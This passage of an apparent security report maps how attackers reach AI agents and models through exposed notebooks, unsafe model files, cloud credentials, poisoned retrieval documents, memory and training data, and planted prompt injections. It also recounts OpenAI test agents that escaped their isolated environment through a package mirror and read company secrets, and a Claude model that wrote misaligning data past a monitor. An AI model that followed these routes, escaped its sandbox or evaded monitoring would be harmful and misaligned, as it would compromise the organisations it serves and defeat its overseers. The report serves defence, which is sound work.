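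Each of the 284 attacks went into one of eight classes according to its main cause. The largest class, with 70 attacks, works through tools, including those connected by MCP. Prompt injection has 57, and supply chains and skills (reusable packages of instructions that an agent loads) have 51. Poisoned memory or retrieved documents account for 34, attacks on agents that write code or operate a computer for 24, hidden backdoors for 19, attacks that spread between agents for 18, and manipulation of goals and plans for 11. These numbers measure what people have written about, not how often attackers use each method, but tools and supply chains together make up 43% of the attacks, which is a good reason to list suppliers carefully.

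Two coders first went through the sources independently and produced 367 distinct attack records between them, only 164 of which appeared in both sets. Some of that gap probably comes from different choices about when to split one attack into two, but it still suggests that a company should have two people draw up its inventory separately and then compare their lists.

The evidence for safeguards is weaker than their number suggests. The review found 452 safeguards and 660 cases in which a source linked one to a particular attack. In 382 of those cases (58%), nobody had tested the safeguard against that attack. In the 278 tested cases, the reviewers rated the protection as strong in 32, partial in 107 and limited in 139. For example, two filters meant to stop poisoned documents from misleading an agent gave only limited protection. Recovery has had the least attention, with 14 safeguards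 that repair a compromised component and two that support the wider response afterwards. The inventory should record which attacks each safeguard has been tested against. Otherwise, a reviewer may later treat a path as closed because a product is advertised as closing it.

### Complete lists that contain no paths

A team can fill in every layer of a checklist without identifying a single attack path. A worked example in *Taking Maestro in Stride* (2026), by the security firm Bishop Fox, applies MAESTRO's layered checklist to an agent that books flights. Under one layer, a vendor's website returns text telling the agent to ignore approval steps. Under another, the agent has more rights than it needs and could alter approvals. The example gives each threat its own remedy but doesn't connect them, although together they let a vendor get the company to pay for a flight that nobody approved. Bishop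 Fox comes close to this path only in a later example, which adds the people involved and the trust boundaries between them.

MITRE's own researchers also had to go beyond their catalogue, ATLAS. When they studied attacks on OpenClaw, an open-source agent, they matched the attackers' behaviour to ATLAS techniques and then drew diagrams of how the attacks unfolded (MITRE, 2026). The diagrams helped them identify the techniques that attackers depend on.

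Dividing the work by team causes a different problem, because teams can miss attack paths that cross their systems. Suppose the retailer asks each department to list its own systems. The product team lists its web pages and notes that suppliers can edit them. The support team lists the agent and says that it searches company documents, without knowing that outsiders write some of them. Finance lists the refund service and the agent's account, which has permission to use it. All three lists are accurate, but none shows the full path from a supplier's edit, through the agent, to a refund.

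The retailer can find such links by asking every team which data its systems read but the team doesn't control, and whose credentials its software can use. Somebody then has to match the teams' answers. The inventory is unfinished if the support agent reads a document store and no team can say who writes to it, or if a program can use an account that no team recognises. One person should be responsible for the combined list, because no department is likely to regard the missing entries as its own.

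## How untrusted files and exposed services lead to cloud credentials

The combined inventory shows which programs handle material from outsiders and which identities those programs can use. Most edges that begin or end in infrastructure connect one of these programs to one of these identities. An attacker uses a flaw to run code on one machine, then looks there for a credential that other systems accept. How far the attacker can go usually depends on the identity behind that credential.

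Five kinds of edge are worth looking for first.

| Edge | What the attacker needs | What the attacker gains |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Untrusted file to running code | A way to supply or replace a file that a program loads unsafely | Commands with that program's rights |
| Exposed service to running code | A notebook or AI service that strangers can reach, with a flaw or no login | Commands on the service's machine |
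| Running code to a cloud identity | Credentials in settings or files, or a metadata service within reach | Use of the account behind them |
| Ordinary user to a platform account | Permission to change or open something that runs under the account | The account's rights, often over a whole project |
| Package mirror to other machines | A way to change what the mirror stores | Commands on machines that install from it |

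### Files that run code when a program loads them

Python programmers often save machine-learning models with pickle, a built-in way of storing objects in a file. The file's instructions for rebuilding an object can run any code. *Pickle in the Middle*, a report by Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, explains that this code runs as soon as a program loads the file, before the program can check the contents. Dataset loaders and configuration templates can have the same weakness, as the dataset worker at Hugging Face did.

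The attacker still has to get the file to a program that will load it. This is easy on a site that accepts uploads, but Unit 42 also managed it without any access to customers' systems. Its targets were customers of Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform for training and running models and agents. When a customer uploaded a model, Google's software library first copied it to a bucket, a storage area whose name is unique across Google Cloud. If the customer hadn't chosen a bucket, the library generated a name from the customer's project ID and region. It checked that a bucket with that name existed but not who owned it, so an attacker who had already created the bucket received the model.

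The attacker then had about 2.5 seconds to replace the file before Google's service read it, and Unit 42's program took 1.4 seconds. The attack only worked against projects that had no default bucket in that region yet, but the attacker needed to know only the project ID, which is often public.

When the customer deployed the model, the replacement file ran code in the model's serving container and collected the container's token. With that token, the researchers could copy models from other deployments in the same Google-managed project, including one with its full trained weights. They could also list the customer's tables in BigQuery, Google's data warehouse, and see who had access to each dataset.

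Google fixed the library by adding a random value to the bucket name on 31 March 2026 and a check on the bucket's owner on 15 April, in version 1.148.0. Google Cloud's *Security bulletins* describe a similar flaw in Vertex AI Experiments, a different part of the platform. A defender who finds one tool with predictable storage names should therefore check the others.

Reviewers can find this edge by looking for code that uses pickle, or Joblib (a Python library built on it), to load files from outside the team, and for loader options that permit custom code. They should also check who owns each storage location that a model passes through. Switching to a format that stores only the weights, such as Safetensors, removes the pickle edge, but other files can still be unsafe. The first flaw at Hugging Face, for example, needed only a data file that pointed to other files. A program that must open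 complicated files from strangers should run in a container with no credentials and no internet access.

### Notebooks and AI services open to the internet

Researchers use notebooks to run code interactively, so anyone with access to a notebook can generally run commands on its server. A flaw in Marimo, an open-source notebook program, let anyone who could reach its built-in terminal run commands without logging in. The Hacker News (2026) describes the flaw, CVE-2026-39987, as critical.

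On 10 May 2026, the security company Sysdig recorded an intrusion that began with this flaw. *AI agent at the wheel* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker started searching the notebook server for credentials 30 seconds after connecting and found two for Amazon's cloud, AWS. The attacker used them to fetch a private key from AWS Secrets Manager, a service for storing passwords and keys, and used that key to log in to a bastion, a server through which administrators reach an internal network. With a password file found on the bastion, the attacker then got into an internal database and copied its contents in under two minutes.

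Clark puts the whole chain at under an hour, but the timestamps in the report span 69 minutes. Much of that was a 48-minute pause after the attacker left the notebook. The attacker made the last database query about six minutes after starting to use the AWS credentials. During that time, the attacker sent 12 requests for the key from 11 IP addresses, so an alarm that counted requests per address could easily have missed them. Clark doesn't say who the victim was, or whether the systems were real or decoys.

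Clark concludes that an AI agent wrote the commands on the bastion as it went along. Some of the evidence is fairly strong. The commands included a comment in Chinese meaning "See what else we can do", and they formatted their output in a way that suits a program more than a person. Clark's weaker argument is that the attacker asked for a table called "credential" with no evidence that it existed, but by Clark's timeline the attacker had requested a list of the database's tables eight seconds earlier. Whether an agent wrote the commands makes little difference to the map, because a person with the same credentials could have followed the same path.

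To find this edge, a defender can compare the organisation's public addresses with the inventory and look for notebooks, model servers and agent dashboards. A password doesn't rule a service out, since the Marimo flaw bypassed the login. Clark recommends updating Marimo to version 0.23.0 or later, or blocking access to the terminal. Putting the notebook behind a private network would also keep outsiders from exploiting flaws that nobody has found yet. These changes don't cancel credentials that somebody has already copied, so Clark also advises replacing every credential stored on a notebook server that has been publicly accessible.

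### Credentials within reach of running code

Code running on a server can usually read whatever the server's own program reads. This often includes the program's environment, the values it receives at startup, where developers frequently put passwords and keys. The attacker in the Marimo case searched the environments of running programs, the application's settings files and the standard AWS credentials file.

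Attackers can also get credentials from the cloud's metadata service. The agents that posed as machines at Hugging Face did so, and Unit 42's replacement model got its token there too. The service gives credentials to an intruder's code just as it does to legitimate software, so neither attack needed a flaw in it.

A reviewer can look in ordinary configuration files for signs of this path: secrets in a container's environment settings, cloud keys stored in files, and containers that can reach the metadata service but don't use the cloud for their work. For each machine, the map should show which cloud account is attached and what that account is allowed to do. Administrators can remove the edge by detaching accounts from machines that don't need them and by blocking containers from the metadata service. They should test the block before applying it, because some programs rely on the service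 in undocumented ways.

Moving secrets from files into a managed store, as is commonly advised, doesn't necessarily cut the attack path. In the Marimo case, the private key was already in such a store, but the stolen AWS credentials had permission to list the secrets there and read that one, so the store only added a step. A defender therefore needs to draw an edge to the key from every identity that can read it.

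### Platform accounts with rights over a whole project

Google Cloud's *Agent Platform access control with IAM* explains that a training job or running model acts with its own identity, not that of the person who started it. By default, this identity is a service agent, an account that Google creates and manages. It can have permission to read all the stored files and BigQuery data in the project. A user with few rights can therefore gain many more by taking control of a job or model that runs under a service agent.

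On 15 January 2026, the security company XM Cyber published two ways to obtain cloud credentials in Vertex AI. *Double Agent* (Shparaga and Hasson, 2026) starts with Agent Engine, the service that runs customers' AI agents. The attacker needs permission to update an existing agent. The researchers added their own code to one of an agent's tools, and it ran the next time somebody triggered the tool. They could then get the token for the agent's cloud account, called a service agent, from the metadata service. By default, that account can read every chat session, the agents' memories and the files in the project's storage. It can also change memories, which could let an intruder influence later sessions.

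The other route goes through Ray, a system for spreading computation across many machines, and it requires even less. A user with the read-only Viewer role for Vertex AI could open a Ray cluster in Google's web console and find a link to a command line with root access on the cluster's main machine. The token on that machine allowed the researchers to read and write the project's stored files and BigQuery data.

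Google told the researchers that the services were "working as intended", and passed the report to its product team to decide whether a fix was necessary. That position is defensible for Agent Engine, because a developer who may update an agent's code can be expected to run code. The problem there is how much the default account can read. The position is harder to defend for the Ray route, because administrators give people a Viewer role expecting that they can't change anything. SC Media reports that Google fixed a similar problem that Unit 42 had found earlier, in which custom training jobs in Vertex AI ran with far more access than a user needed to start one.

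Unit 42's *Double Agents*, a separate investigation of the default Agent Engine account, confirmed that the account could read every storage bucket in the customer's project. It could also download private container images belonging to Google, though Google says other controls stop it from altering the images used in production. After the report, Google revised its documentation to explain how Vertex AI uses these accounts and recommended that customers replace the default account with their own, limited to the permissions the agent needs.

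An edge exists only where both the account's permissions and the token's scope allow the step. A Google token's scope is a separate limit on which services will accept it. The account on the Ray cluster had permission to create tokens for other accounts, which would normally open many more paths, but the token's scope blocked that step. Unit 42 found the reverse in Agent Engine, where the token's scope covered Gmail and Google Drive but the account had no permission to use them. A reviewer who checked only permissions or only scope would have drawn paths that an attacker couldn't follow.

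Platform accounts are easy to miss because Google's permissions page includes the roles Google has granted only if a separate checkbox is selected. The effectiveIdentity field contains the account an agent actually uses, according to Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime*. This field is worth checking because XM Cyber's findings describe the defaults in January, which a project may no longer match.

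Shparaga and Hasson recommend restricting the permission to update agents, and removing access to Ray clusters from viewers who don't need to run anything on them. Google now offers a more thorough remedy for agents by giving each one its own identity. According to Google Cloud, programs don't share such an identity by default, and developers can't create long-lived keys for it. Its tokens are tied to a certificate, so a copied token fails outside the agent's environment.

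This removes the edge from a stolen token to an attacker's computer. It probably doesn't stop an intruder who runs code inside the agent's environment and uses the token there, so the agent's permissions still matter. Turning off the restriction on where tokens work, which Google strongly discourages, can also undo much of the benefit. So can granting a role to every agent in a project or organisation at once, which Google suggests only for common needs such as logging. Google's list of services that support agent identities doesn't include Ray clusters, so the Ray route needs a separate fix.

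### Shared package mirrors and image caches

An attacker who can change what a package mirror stores may be able to run code on every machine that installs from it, including machines the attacker cannot otherwise reach.

OpenAI's test agents tried this in July 2026, in an attack separate from the path into Hugging Face. OpenAI's mirror ran on JFrog's Artifactory, which also kept copies of container images. Beginning on 9 July, an agent used a previously unknown flaw, later numbered CVE-2026-66384, to make Artifactory fetch an image that agents had published elsewhere and store it under the name of a trusted CyberGym benchmark image. OpenAI says the agent was trying to get its assigned test target to run the substituted image, which would have given the agent control of the target and let it complete its task.

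The substitution worked, but OpenAI found no evidence that any machine fetched or ran the image. That could have happened if the test system had created or restarted a target container while the substituted image was in the cache. A map should therefore include the edge from the agent to the cache, which the incident confirmed. Although nobody is known to have used the edge from the cache to the target, the map should include it too, because an ordinary restart might have completed the path.

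A defender can recognise the second edge in deployment settings that refer to an image by name and version. Referring to it by digest, a fingerprint computed from the image's contents, is safer because a substituted image would not match. The digest has to come from somewhere other than the cache, or an attacker could supply one that matches the substituted image. For the first edge, the defender needs to know who can send requests to the mirror and which outside sources it can fetch from.

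The mirror's credentials created more attack paths. OpenAI had given many research workloads the same Artifactory credential so that they could install packages. On 26 June, agents combined that credential with a flaw in how Artifactory renewed tokens and obtained administrator rights. OpenAI rebuilt the mirror on 6 July, stopped giving new workloads the shared credential and blocked the vulnerable functions. Two days later, agents were using the rebuilt mirror to reach the internet. On 13 July, they used a different flaw to run code on it and steal the key that signs its administrator tokens.

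The mirror's position made these flaws serious because a new flaw could reopen the route from the isolated test environments to the internet. The mirror was also close to other valuable identities. On 19 July, OpenAI's security team received an alert about unusual use of the cloud roles attached to Artifactory. Within three hours, agents had read 956 secrets from the company's cloud secrets service, including credentials for its security monitoring tool. OpenAI eventually removed Artifactory from the affected research environment.

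### One flaw, different destinations

Sysdig recorded a second intrusion through the Marimo flaw on 29 May. In *Agentic threat actor hits the orchestration plane*, Clark reports that the attacker used a Docker socket and then accessed Kubernetes credentials. Docker is a common program for running containers, and other software controls it through the socket. A container that can use the socket can usually start another container with full access to the machine. Defenders can find this edge by looking for the socket in container configurations, and can remove the edge by taking the socket out of them.

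The two Marimo intrusions began with the same flaw, but one led to a database and the other to the system that manages containers. A vulnerability scanner would have given both notebook servers the same warning, so a defender would have had to look at the keys and connections available on each server to tell them apart.

Narrow permissions can also stop a path early, as they did when Kubernetes denied the Hugging Face agent's wider requests. Defenders can find and remove excess permissions without knowing whether a program has a flaw. For each program that handles files or requests from outsiders, they can assume that an attacker already runs code there and list everything the program's account can read, change or create. The retailer's photo program, for instance, only needs to receive a photo and return a smaller one. If its account can also open the order records, the retailer can remove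 that permission.

The list should also include identities that an attacker could reach by exploiting a further flaw. On 19 July, agents in OpenAI's research environment used a publicly known Linux flaw to get from an Artifactory container to root access on its machine, and later gained administrator rights over the whole cluster. Containers on a machine share its Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Until administrators fix such a flaw, the map should have an edge from every container on the machine to all the credentials the machine holds.

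## How stolen access reaches stored data, agent memory and the model

In one of the Vertex AI cases, a user with a read-only role could obtain a token that had permission to change a project's stored files. An intruder with such a token could copy the files. If an agent later reads the files or a model learns from them, the intruder could also influence that agent or model by changing the files, even though the token doesn't give direct access to either.

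The value of write access therefore depends on what reads the store afterwards. An intruder who can edit the retailer's refund documents can influence every refund the support agent considers, but editing an archive that nobody opens achieves very little. Security researchers use the term "poisoning" for altering documents, agent memory or training data so that a model or agent later behaves as the attacker wants.

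| What the intruder changes | Access needed | When the change takes effect | Evidence that remains |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Documents an agent retrieves | Write access to any source that the agent's search covers | At the next matching question, once the search index includes the change | The altered document |
| Agent memory | Write access to the memory store, or a way to get the agent to save something | When a later request brings the entry back, perhaps weeks afterwards | The entry, often with no record of its source |
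| Training or fine-tuning data | A way to add or change examples before a training run | After the next run and release, often months later | The examples, if the company kept that exact dataset |
| The model file | Write access to the file, or to the setting that selects it | When a server next loads the model | A file that differs from the approved one |

The delay grows down the table until the last row. A replaced model file can take effect as soon as a server restarts.

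### Documents an agent retrieves

The support agent's software splits each document into passages and turns each passage into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a customer asks about refunds, the software picks the passages whose numbers are closest to those of the question, and the model writes its answer from them. Developers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. To succeed, a poisoned passage has to match the question well enough for the search to pick it, and then has to change the answer.

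According to *Needle-in-RAG* (2026), studies commonly assume an attacker who can write to part of the document collection but can't choose users' questions and has little or no access to the model. An intruder with a stolen write credential may have an advantage over that attacker, because the intruder can edit a passage the agent already retrieves instead of adding a document and hoping the search picks it.

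The PoisonedRAG attack succeeded 90% of the time on standard question-answering benchmarks, according to *Semantic Chameleon* (2026). *ToxicRAG* (2026) studies attacks that plant only one document for each question they target. However, *Confundo* (2026) argues that earlier attacks worked only when the documents were short enough that the software didn't split them.

In *When Poison Fails After Retrieval*, Nie, Li and colleagues (2026) compared how well a whole planted document matched a question with how well its best passage matched after the document was cut into passages. At the smallest passage size, documents from three older attacks kept a median of only 30% to 34% of their original match. All of them fell below the 70% that a passage needed to get past the reranker, a second program that reorders the search results. An attack that Nie and colleagues designed with passages in mind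 kept 81%. These percentages don't show how often the final answer changed, but they suggest that ordinary document processing blocks some poisoning by accident and that attackers can adapt to it.

A planted document can do harm even if it contains no instructions. *Reliability Stress Testing of RAG Retrieval under Query-Relevant Corpus Poisoning* (2026) examines documents that do harm by resembling the question. The software passes only a few passages to the model, so a lookalike can push out the correct one. An intruder at the retailer could add several bland passages about refunds that crowd out the one stating the refund limit, and a filter that looks for hidden commands would not catch them.

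The change takes effect quickly. *Towards Secure Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026), a review, treats the attack as effectively complete once the system has collected and indexed the content. The altered document stays in the store, so this is the easiest kind of poisoning to investigate, provided the software records which passages it supplied for each answer. Automatic defences are less dependable. *Semantic Chameleon* summarises a test of 13 poisoning methods against seven defences. Combining defences worked better than using a single one but still left some risk.

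### Agent memory

An agent's software searches the agent's memory much as it searches documents. The agent writes most of the entries in that memory, so an outsider may be able to plant an entry without a credential.

*Memory Injection Attacks on LLM Agents via Query-Only Interaction* (Dong, Xu and colleagues, 2025) describes MINJA, an attack in which an ordinary user plants records in an agent's memory just by sending it requests. The researchers tested one agent that shops online, one that looks up patients' medical records and one that answers exam questions. Each agent used its records of earlier requests as examples when it handled new ones. In one medical test, the attack aimed to make the agent answer questions about one patient with another patient's data. For most of the tests, the researchers mixed 15 attack requests with 50 ordinary ones, then asked 30 new questions of the kind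 a victim might ask.

The best-known result, a 98.2% injection success rate, is the share of attack requests that got the agent to produce and record the attacker's reasoning, and it doesn't measure harm to anyone else. The agent then used that reasoning to answer 76.8% of victims' questions, ranging from 57% in the patient test to 99% for one version of the shopping agent.

The 98.2% hardly matters for an intruder who can already write to the memory store, because the intruder can insert records directly. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* (2026) notes that an earlier attack, AgentPoison, assumed this access. The second figure is more relevant here, although MINJA's records had to look like ordinary requests and the intruder's would not have to.

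MINJA also assumes that all users share one memory, a design that Dong and colleagues say is common. If the retailer keeps each customer's memory separate, a dishonest customer can poison only their own entries unless they take over someone else's account.

The attack may also be weaker against a memory that is already in use. *Memory Poisoning Attack and Defense on Memory Based LLM-Agents* (Sunil, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) repeated the patient test on two smaller models. With an empty memory, the attack succeeded in 62% of trials on one model and 53% on the other. When the memory already held six legitimate records, the rates fell to 6.67% and zero. Dong and colleagues had also tried adding ordinary records. Success in their patient test fell from 69% to 31% as the number of ordinary requests rose from 25 to 100, but it stayed above 80% in the medication and shopping tests.

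The difference may arise because Dong and colleagues used ordinary requests unrelated to the victim, whereas two of the six records in the later study by Sunil and colleagues were about the victim patient and so competed directly with the planted ones. If so, an agent is most exposed on subjects with few records in its memory, such as a new customer. But Sunil and colleagues tested only one pair of patients, with a search method that compares spelling rather than meaning, so their result is weak evidence that existing records protect an agent's memory from planted ones.

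In *When Agents Remember Too Much*, Torres, Shrestha and Misra (2026) attacked office assistants that read their user's email and calendar. The attacker could only send messages and had no access to the agent or its memory. In one example, the attacker sends an email claiming that a colleague's address has changed. The agent saves the new address, and when the user later asks it to write to the colleague, it sends the message to the attacker. The researchers ran 16 such scenarios on five memory designs and four models, after each agent had built up memories from a simulated working week. The agents saved the planted content about 98% of the time, and on average about 60% of planted entries later changed what the agent did.

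The delay depends on when somebody makes a request that retrieves the entry. Chu describes a document that corrupts an agent's memory and influences an unrelated session weeks later. Chu calls this a production incident but names no company or date, so it is safer to read it as something that could happen. None of the benchmarks in Chu's survey, which ran to April 2026, tested attacks that work across sessions. *MemPoison* (2026), a benchmark published in July, begins to fill that gap. Across ten agents, poisoned memories shifted between 55% and 67% of responses towards the attacker's target. Cleaning the memory reduced the overall rate to 27%.

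Investigators can usually find a false entry in an agent's memory, but they may not be able to tell where it came from. Some agents save a summary or a list of facts instead of the original message, so a false claim from a stranger's email may look just like something the user said.

### Training and fine-tuning data

An intruder who alters training data can give a model a backdoor, which is behaviour that appears only when the input contains a particular trigger. The model will appear normal in tests that don't include the trigger.

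In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) tested the earlier assumption that an attacker must control a fixed percentage of the training data, which would make large models very hard to poison. The team, mainly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 models from scratch, ranging from 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave larger models proportionally more text. They added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to each model's training data to teach it to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase.

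The backdoor failed with 100 poisoned documents but worked with 250 at every model size, even though the largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training text. The researchers judged success by perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is. A rise of 50 after the trigger meant noticeable gibberish, and the perplexity of the poisoned models' output rose by more than 200.

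The same pattern appeared in fine-tuning, the shorter training that adapts a finished model. Souly and colleagues taught Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, to refuse harmful requests unless a trigger followed the request. The attack's success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples, and increasing the clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made little difference. The model still refused harmful requests without the trigger and did about as well as before on standard tests.

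The study has limits that matter for attack paths. Its largest model was small by current standards, and the backdoors made models produce gibberish, switch from English to German, or comply with harmful requests. The researchers didn't try to make an agent misuse its tools, which might take more examples. They also didn't test whether a backdoor planted in the first stage of training survives the usual safety training afterward, and they call earlier findings on that inconclusive. Further training on clean data slowly weakened the German backdoor, at a rate that depended on how they had planted it.

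Fine-tuning data is probably the more practical target for an intruder inside a company. The dataset is smaller, the company keeps it in its own storage, and the next training run may be only weeks away. Souly and colleagues considered attackers who edit public web pages or infiltrate the contractors who write examples, but someone with a stolen storage credential could add a few hundred rows in seconds.

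Anthropic has shown that harmful data can pass the screening a company does before training. In *Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues (2026) instructed a Claude model to write data that would make a small research model misaligned, meaning that it would behave in ways its developers don't want. The data also had to get past a monitor similar to those Anthropic uses in production. Claude could practise against the monitor, and given enough attempts it succeeded, mostly by hiding the behaviour in fiction and role-play. The researchers deliberately made the test one-sided, and the monitor is only one of Anthropic's defences. An intruder who could write to a dataset but couldn't query the screening system would have a harder task, so the map should show who can query that system.

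### The model file

An intruder who can write to a company's model storage can replace a model file, or change the model registry setting that determines which version servers load, without waiting for a training run. The change reaches every user the next time a server loads the model.

The replacement has to work about as well as the original to avoid suspicion. An intruder who can also read the model file could copy it, fine-tune the copy elsewhere on poisoned examples and replace the original with it. Souly and colleagues' experiments suggest that such a model could pass ordinary tests, but the experiments did not include the substitution itself. Once the altered model is in place, a backdoor in its weights can stay inactive indefinitely.

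Nobody can tell what a model has learned to do by reading its weights, so investigators learn little from inspecting a suspicious model file. But changing even one number in the file changes its digest, so a company that recorded the approved file's digest can detect a substitution in minutes. Without that record, the company may have nothing to compare the file with.

### Links that researchers have tested separately

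Each of these experiments starts with the poison already in place or with the attacker already able to deliver it. Work on cloud credentials shows how an intruder gains write access in the first place. Combining the two steps into one attack path is an inference, and multiplying their success rates would be misleading because each team chose conditions that suited the step it was studying.

No incident described so far is known to have followed the full path to an altered production model. Unit 42's researchers came closest when they swapped a model file in Vertex AI, but their file wasn't meant to give customers subtly different answers.

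The inference is still reasonable. A storage service accepts a new file from anyone with a valid credential, whether the file is a photo or a training example, and a training program reads whatever is in the folder. It is uncertain whether the altered material would have the effect the intruder wants in a system the intruder can't test. The experiments make that fairly likely for retrieved documents and memory, but there is much less evidence for a backdoor that has to survive a large company's full training process.

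### Why repairing the server is not enough

The usual response to an intrusion is to fix the flaw, rebuild the affected machines and replace the stolen credentials. These steps remove the intruder's access but leave in place whatever the intruder wrote.

Suppose an intruder takes over the retailer's photo program on 1 March and finds a credential that allows writing to the fine-tuning data. The intruder changes 300 examples that day. The security team discovers the break-in on 10 March, rebuilds the container and replaces every credential it held. In June the retailer fine-tunes its model on the altered data, and in July customers start receiving refunds they shouldn't. If the retailer keeps its storage logs for 90 days, the record of the change is deleted at the end of May. The new model looks like the cause to investigators in July.

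Poisoned data can also remain in the system after someone corrects the original source. If the retailer corrects a refund document, the search index may still hold the old passages until the software rebuilds it. An agent that has saved the false rule in its memory will keep the entry, and a model trained on the agent's past conversations may keep repeating the rule even after somebody deletes that entry. Restoring a backup helps only if the backup is older than the change, so the team has to know when the intruder first gained write access.

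Truong-Le and colleagues therefore list removing poisoned documents, cleaning memory and rolling back dependencies separately from containing an attack. This cleanup is much easier if the company set up its stores before the attack to record who wrote what.

### Controls on who can write

The most direct control is to give each store a separate identity for writing and withhold it from programs that only read. The support agent only needs to read refund documents, so its account shouldn't be able to change them. The account that serves a model needs read access to the model file, but only the release process should be able to replace it. An attacker who steals a read credential can then still copy data, but can't use the credential to change what the agent reads or replace the model.

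Separate identities don't stop a legitimate writer, such as a supplier allowed to edit product pages, from adding hostile content. They also help less with memory, because an agent with memory must be able to write to its own store. Keeping each user's memory separate removes MINJA's path from one user to another, but leaves the path from a stranger's email to its recipient.

### Signed and versioned data and models

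A digital signature lets a program check who approved a file and whether anyone has changed it since. The program that loads a model or starts a training run should make this check immediately before it opens the file. Unit 42's substitution in Vertex AI happened after upload, so a check at upload would have missed it.

A signature can't show that the contents were sound when somebody approved them. If an intruder has already poisoned the training data, the release process will sign the resulting model like any other. Signing a dataset that nobody has examined has the same weakness. An intruder who gets the signing key can approve anything, much as the agents at Hugging Face could issue their own identity tokens. The machines that train, store and serve models should therefore have no access to the key that signs them.

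Versioning means keeping every earlier copy of a document, dataset or model and recording which identity made each change. In the retailer's case, it would have let investigators find the 300 changed rows by comparing the June training data with February's, though it doesn't prevent poisoning. It fails if the identity that writes new versions can also delete old ones, because an intruder using that identity can delete the copies needed for comparison.

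### A recorded origin for each memory entry

If every memory entry records its source, the agent's software can treat a stranger's claim differently from the user's own words, and investigators can later remove everything that came from a particular sender. Torres and colleagues built a system that treats entries differently according to their source. It checks each entry before the agent saves it and can check it again when the agent retrieves it. They report that the system sharply reduced the attack's success while the agents stayed useful.

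The middle of the system's three levels of strictness can save the new address used in the changed-address attack. At this level, a language model scores how risky each type of entry is and how well it can identify the source. The software multiplies the type's risk by one minus the source score and rejects the entry if the result is 0.6 or more. An instruction from an unknown outsider scores 0.8, so the software rejects it. A new email address from the same outsider scores only 0.08 because the rules treat contact details as low-risk, and the software saves it if the model also judges it useful enough. The strictest level checks specifically whether an entry could redirect messages, and the check at retrieval should drop claims from outsiders that nobody can verify.

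Recording where a message came from gives less protection against an intruder who has taken over a trusted account. Under the same rules, an instruction sent from a colleague's mailbox scores only 0.2. The origin label must also stay attached when the agent combines several messages into one summary, and the safest choice is to give the summary the trust level of its least trusted source.

Filters that judge an entry by its wording can miss attacks or block harmless entries. Dong and colleagues asked GPT-4o to spot MINJA's requests. With a prompt written for the medical agent, it caught 131 of 135 in the patient test but none of the 135 aimed at the shopping agent. With a more general prompt, it caught 53 of those 135 but also flagged 34 of 50 harmless requests in the patient test. Sunil and colleagues found that a strict trust-score threshold could block every entry, while a loose one missed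 subtle attacks.

Checking entries one at a time can also miss attacks that combine several. *Benign Alone, Harmful Together* describes an attack built from experiences that each look harmless on their own. For the most important facts, it is safer not to rely on memory at all. The retailer's agent can look up a customer's address and the refund limit in the official records each time it needs them, so that a false memory of either can't affect a payment.

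## How text turns an agent into the attacker's next step

An attacker who can get text in front of an agent can put instructions in that text, and may not need to poison a store and wait. Delivering the text often takes no stolen access. For example, the retailer's support agent reads emails from strangers, and a coding agent reads problem reports, web pages and other people's code.

A map should show an indirect prompt injection, in which an agent follows instructions hidden in content it reads, as two edges. The edge from the text to the agent's goal works only some of the time, because the model may ignore the text. The edge from the goal back to infrastructure or data works as reliably as any other tool call, because the program behind the tool runs it under the agent's account.

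The text can sit in places that people don't usually think of as input. Schneider describes a demonstration in which researchers put instructions in the descriptive tags of a cloud server, and an agent checking the account's security followed them. In July 2026, the AI Now Institute showed that text planted in an open-source library could get two coding agents, Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, to run an attacker's code. The user only had to ask the agent to check the library for security flaws. The attack worked with models as recent as Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5.

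### The confused deputy

Programs were misusing their authority on behalf of other people long before language models. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes a compiler, a program that translates source code, on a computer that many customers shared. The compiler recorded statistics about its use, so the administrators let it write to files in its own directory. Customers could name a file to receive debugging output, and one customer named the billing file, which was in the same directory. The customer had no right to change that file but the compiler did, so the operating system let the compiler overwrite the billing records with debugging output.

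Hardy concluded that the compiler had authority from two sources, the customer and the administrators, and no way to specify which one it was using. The code that wrote the output had been correct until the administrators gave the compiler its extra permission. Checking for the billing file's name wouldn't have solved the problem, because the directory held other sensitive files and would hold more later.

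The engineers first added a way for a program to choose between its two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two. Hardy preferred capabilities, which are references that both identify a file and give permission to use it. Under that system, the customer would have had to give the compiler a capability for the billing file, which the customer didn't have.

An agent can be a more dangerous deputy than the compiler because someone who steers it can choose both the target and the action, from everything its tools allow. Hardy's customer could choose only which file the compiler overwrote. That customer also ran the compiler himself, whereas in an indirect prompt injection the attacker is whoever wrote the text and the person using the agent is usually innocent. Defences against dishonest users therefore don't stop these attackers.

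### Acts-as edges

When instructing an agent lets a person use the identity the agent works under, the map needs an acts-as edge from that person to that identity. For example, the person who builds an agent in Microsoft's Copilot Studio (its maker) can connect it to other systems with the maker's own credentials. *Introducing Attack Path Management for Entra Agents in BloodHound Enterprise* (Shamir, 2026) describes an employee with few rights who is allowed to use such an agent. The agent fetches data as its maker, and the system that holds the data never checks what the employee is allowed to see.

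Each setting is reasonable. The employee is supposed to use the agent, the maker set up the connection on purpose, and the maker needs access to the data for other work. A reviewer who checked either person's permissions alone would find nothing wrong.

Shamir, whose company sells software that finds these edges, writes that the maker's permissions are what matter. Those permissions set the upper limit, but an employee who can only ask the agent questions and a colleague who can edit it need separate edges. The employee gets what the agent's tools will return, so if the only tool searches one folder, the edge leads to that folder and not to everything the maker can open. The colleague is much closer to the limit, being able to change the agent's instructions and tools while it keeps working under the maker's identity.

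If an agent doesn't require users to sign in and also uses its maker's credentials, anyone with the link can reach data that normally requires a login. Public access may be intentional, as with a customer service agent, but the team that approved it may never see the page where someone else configured the connection. Microsoft now lets administrators restrict both anonymous access and the use of makers' credentials.

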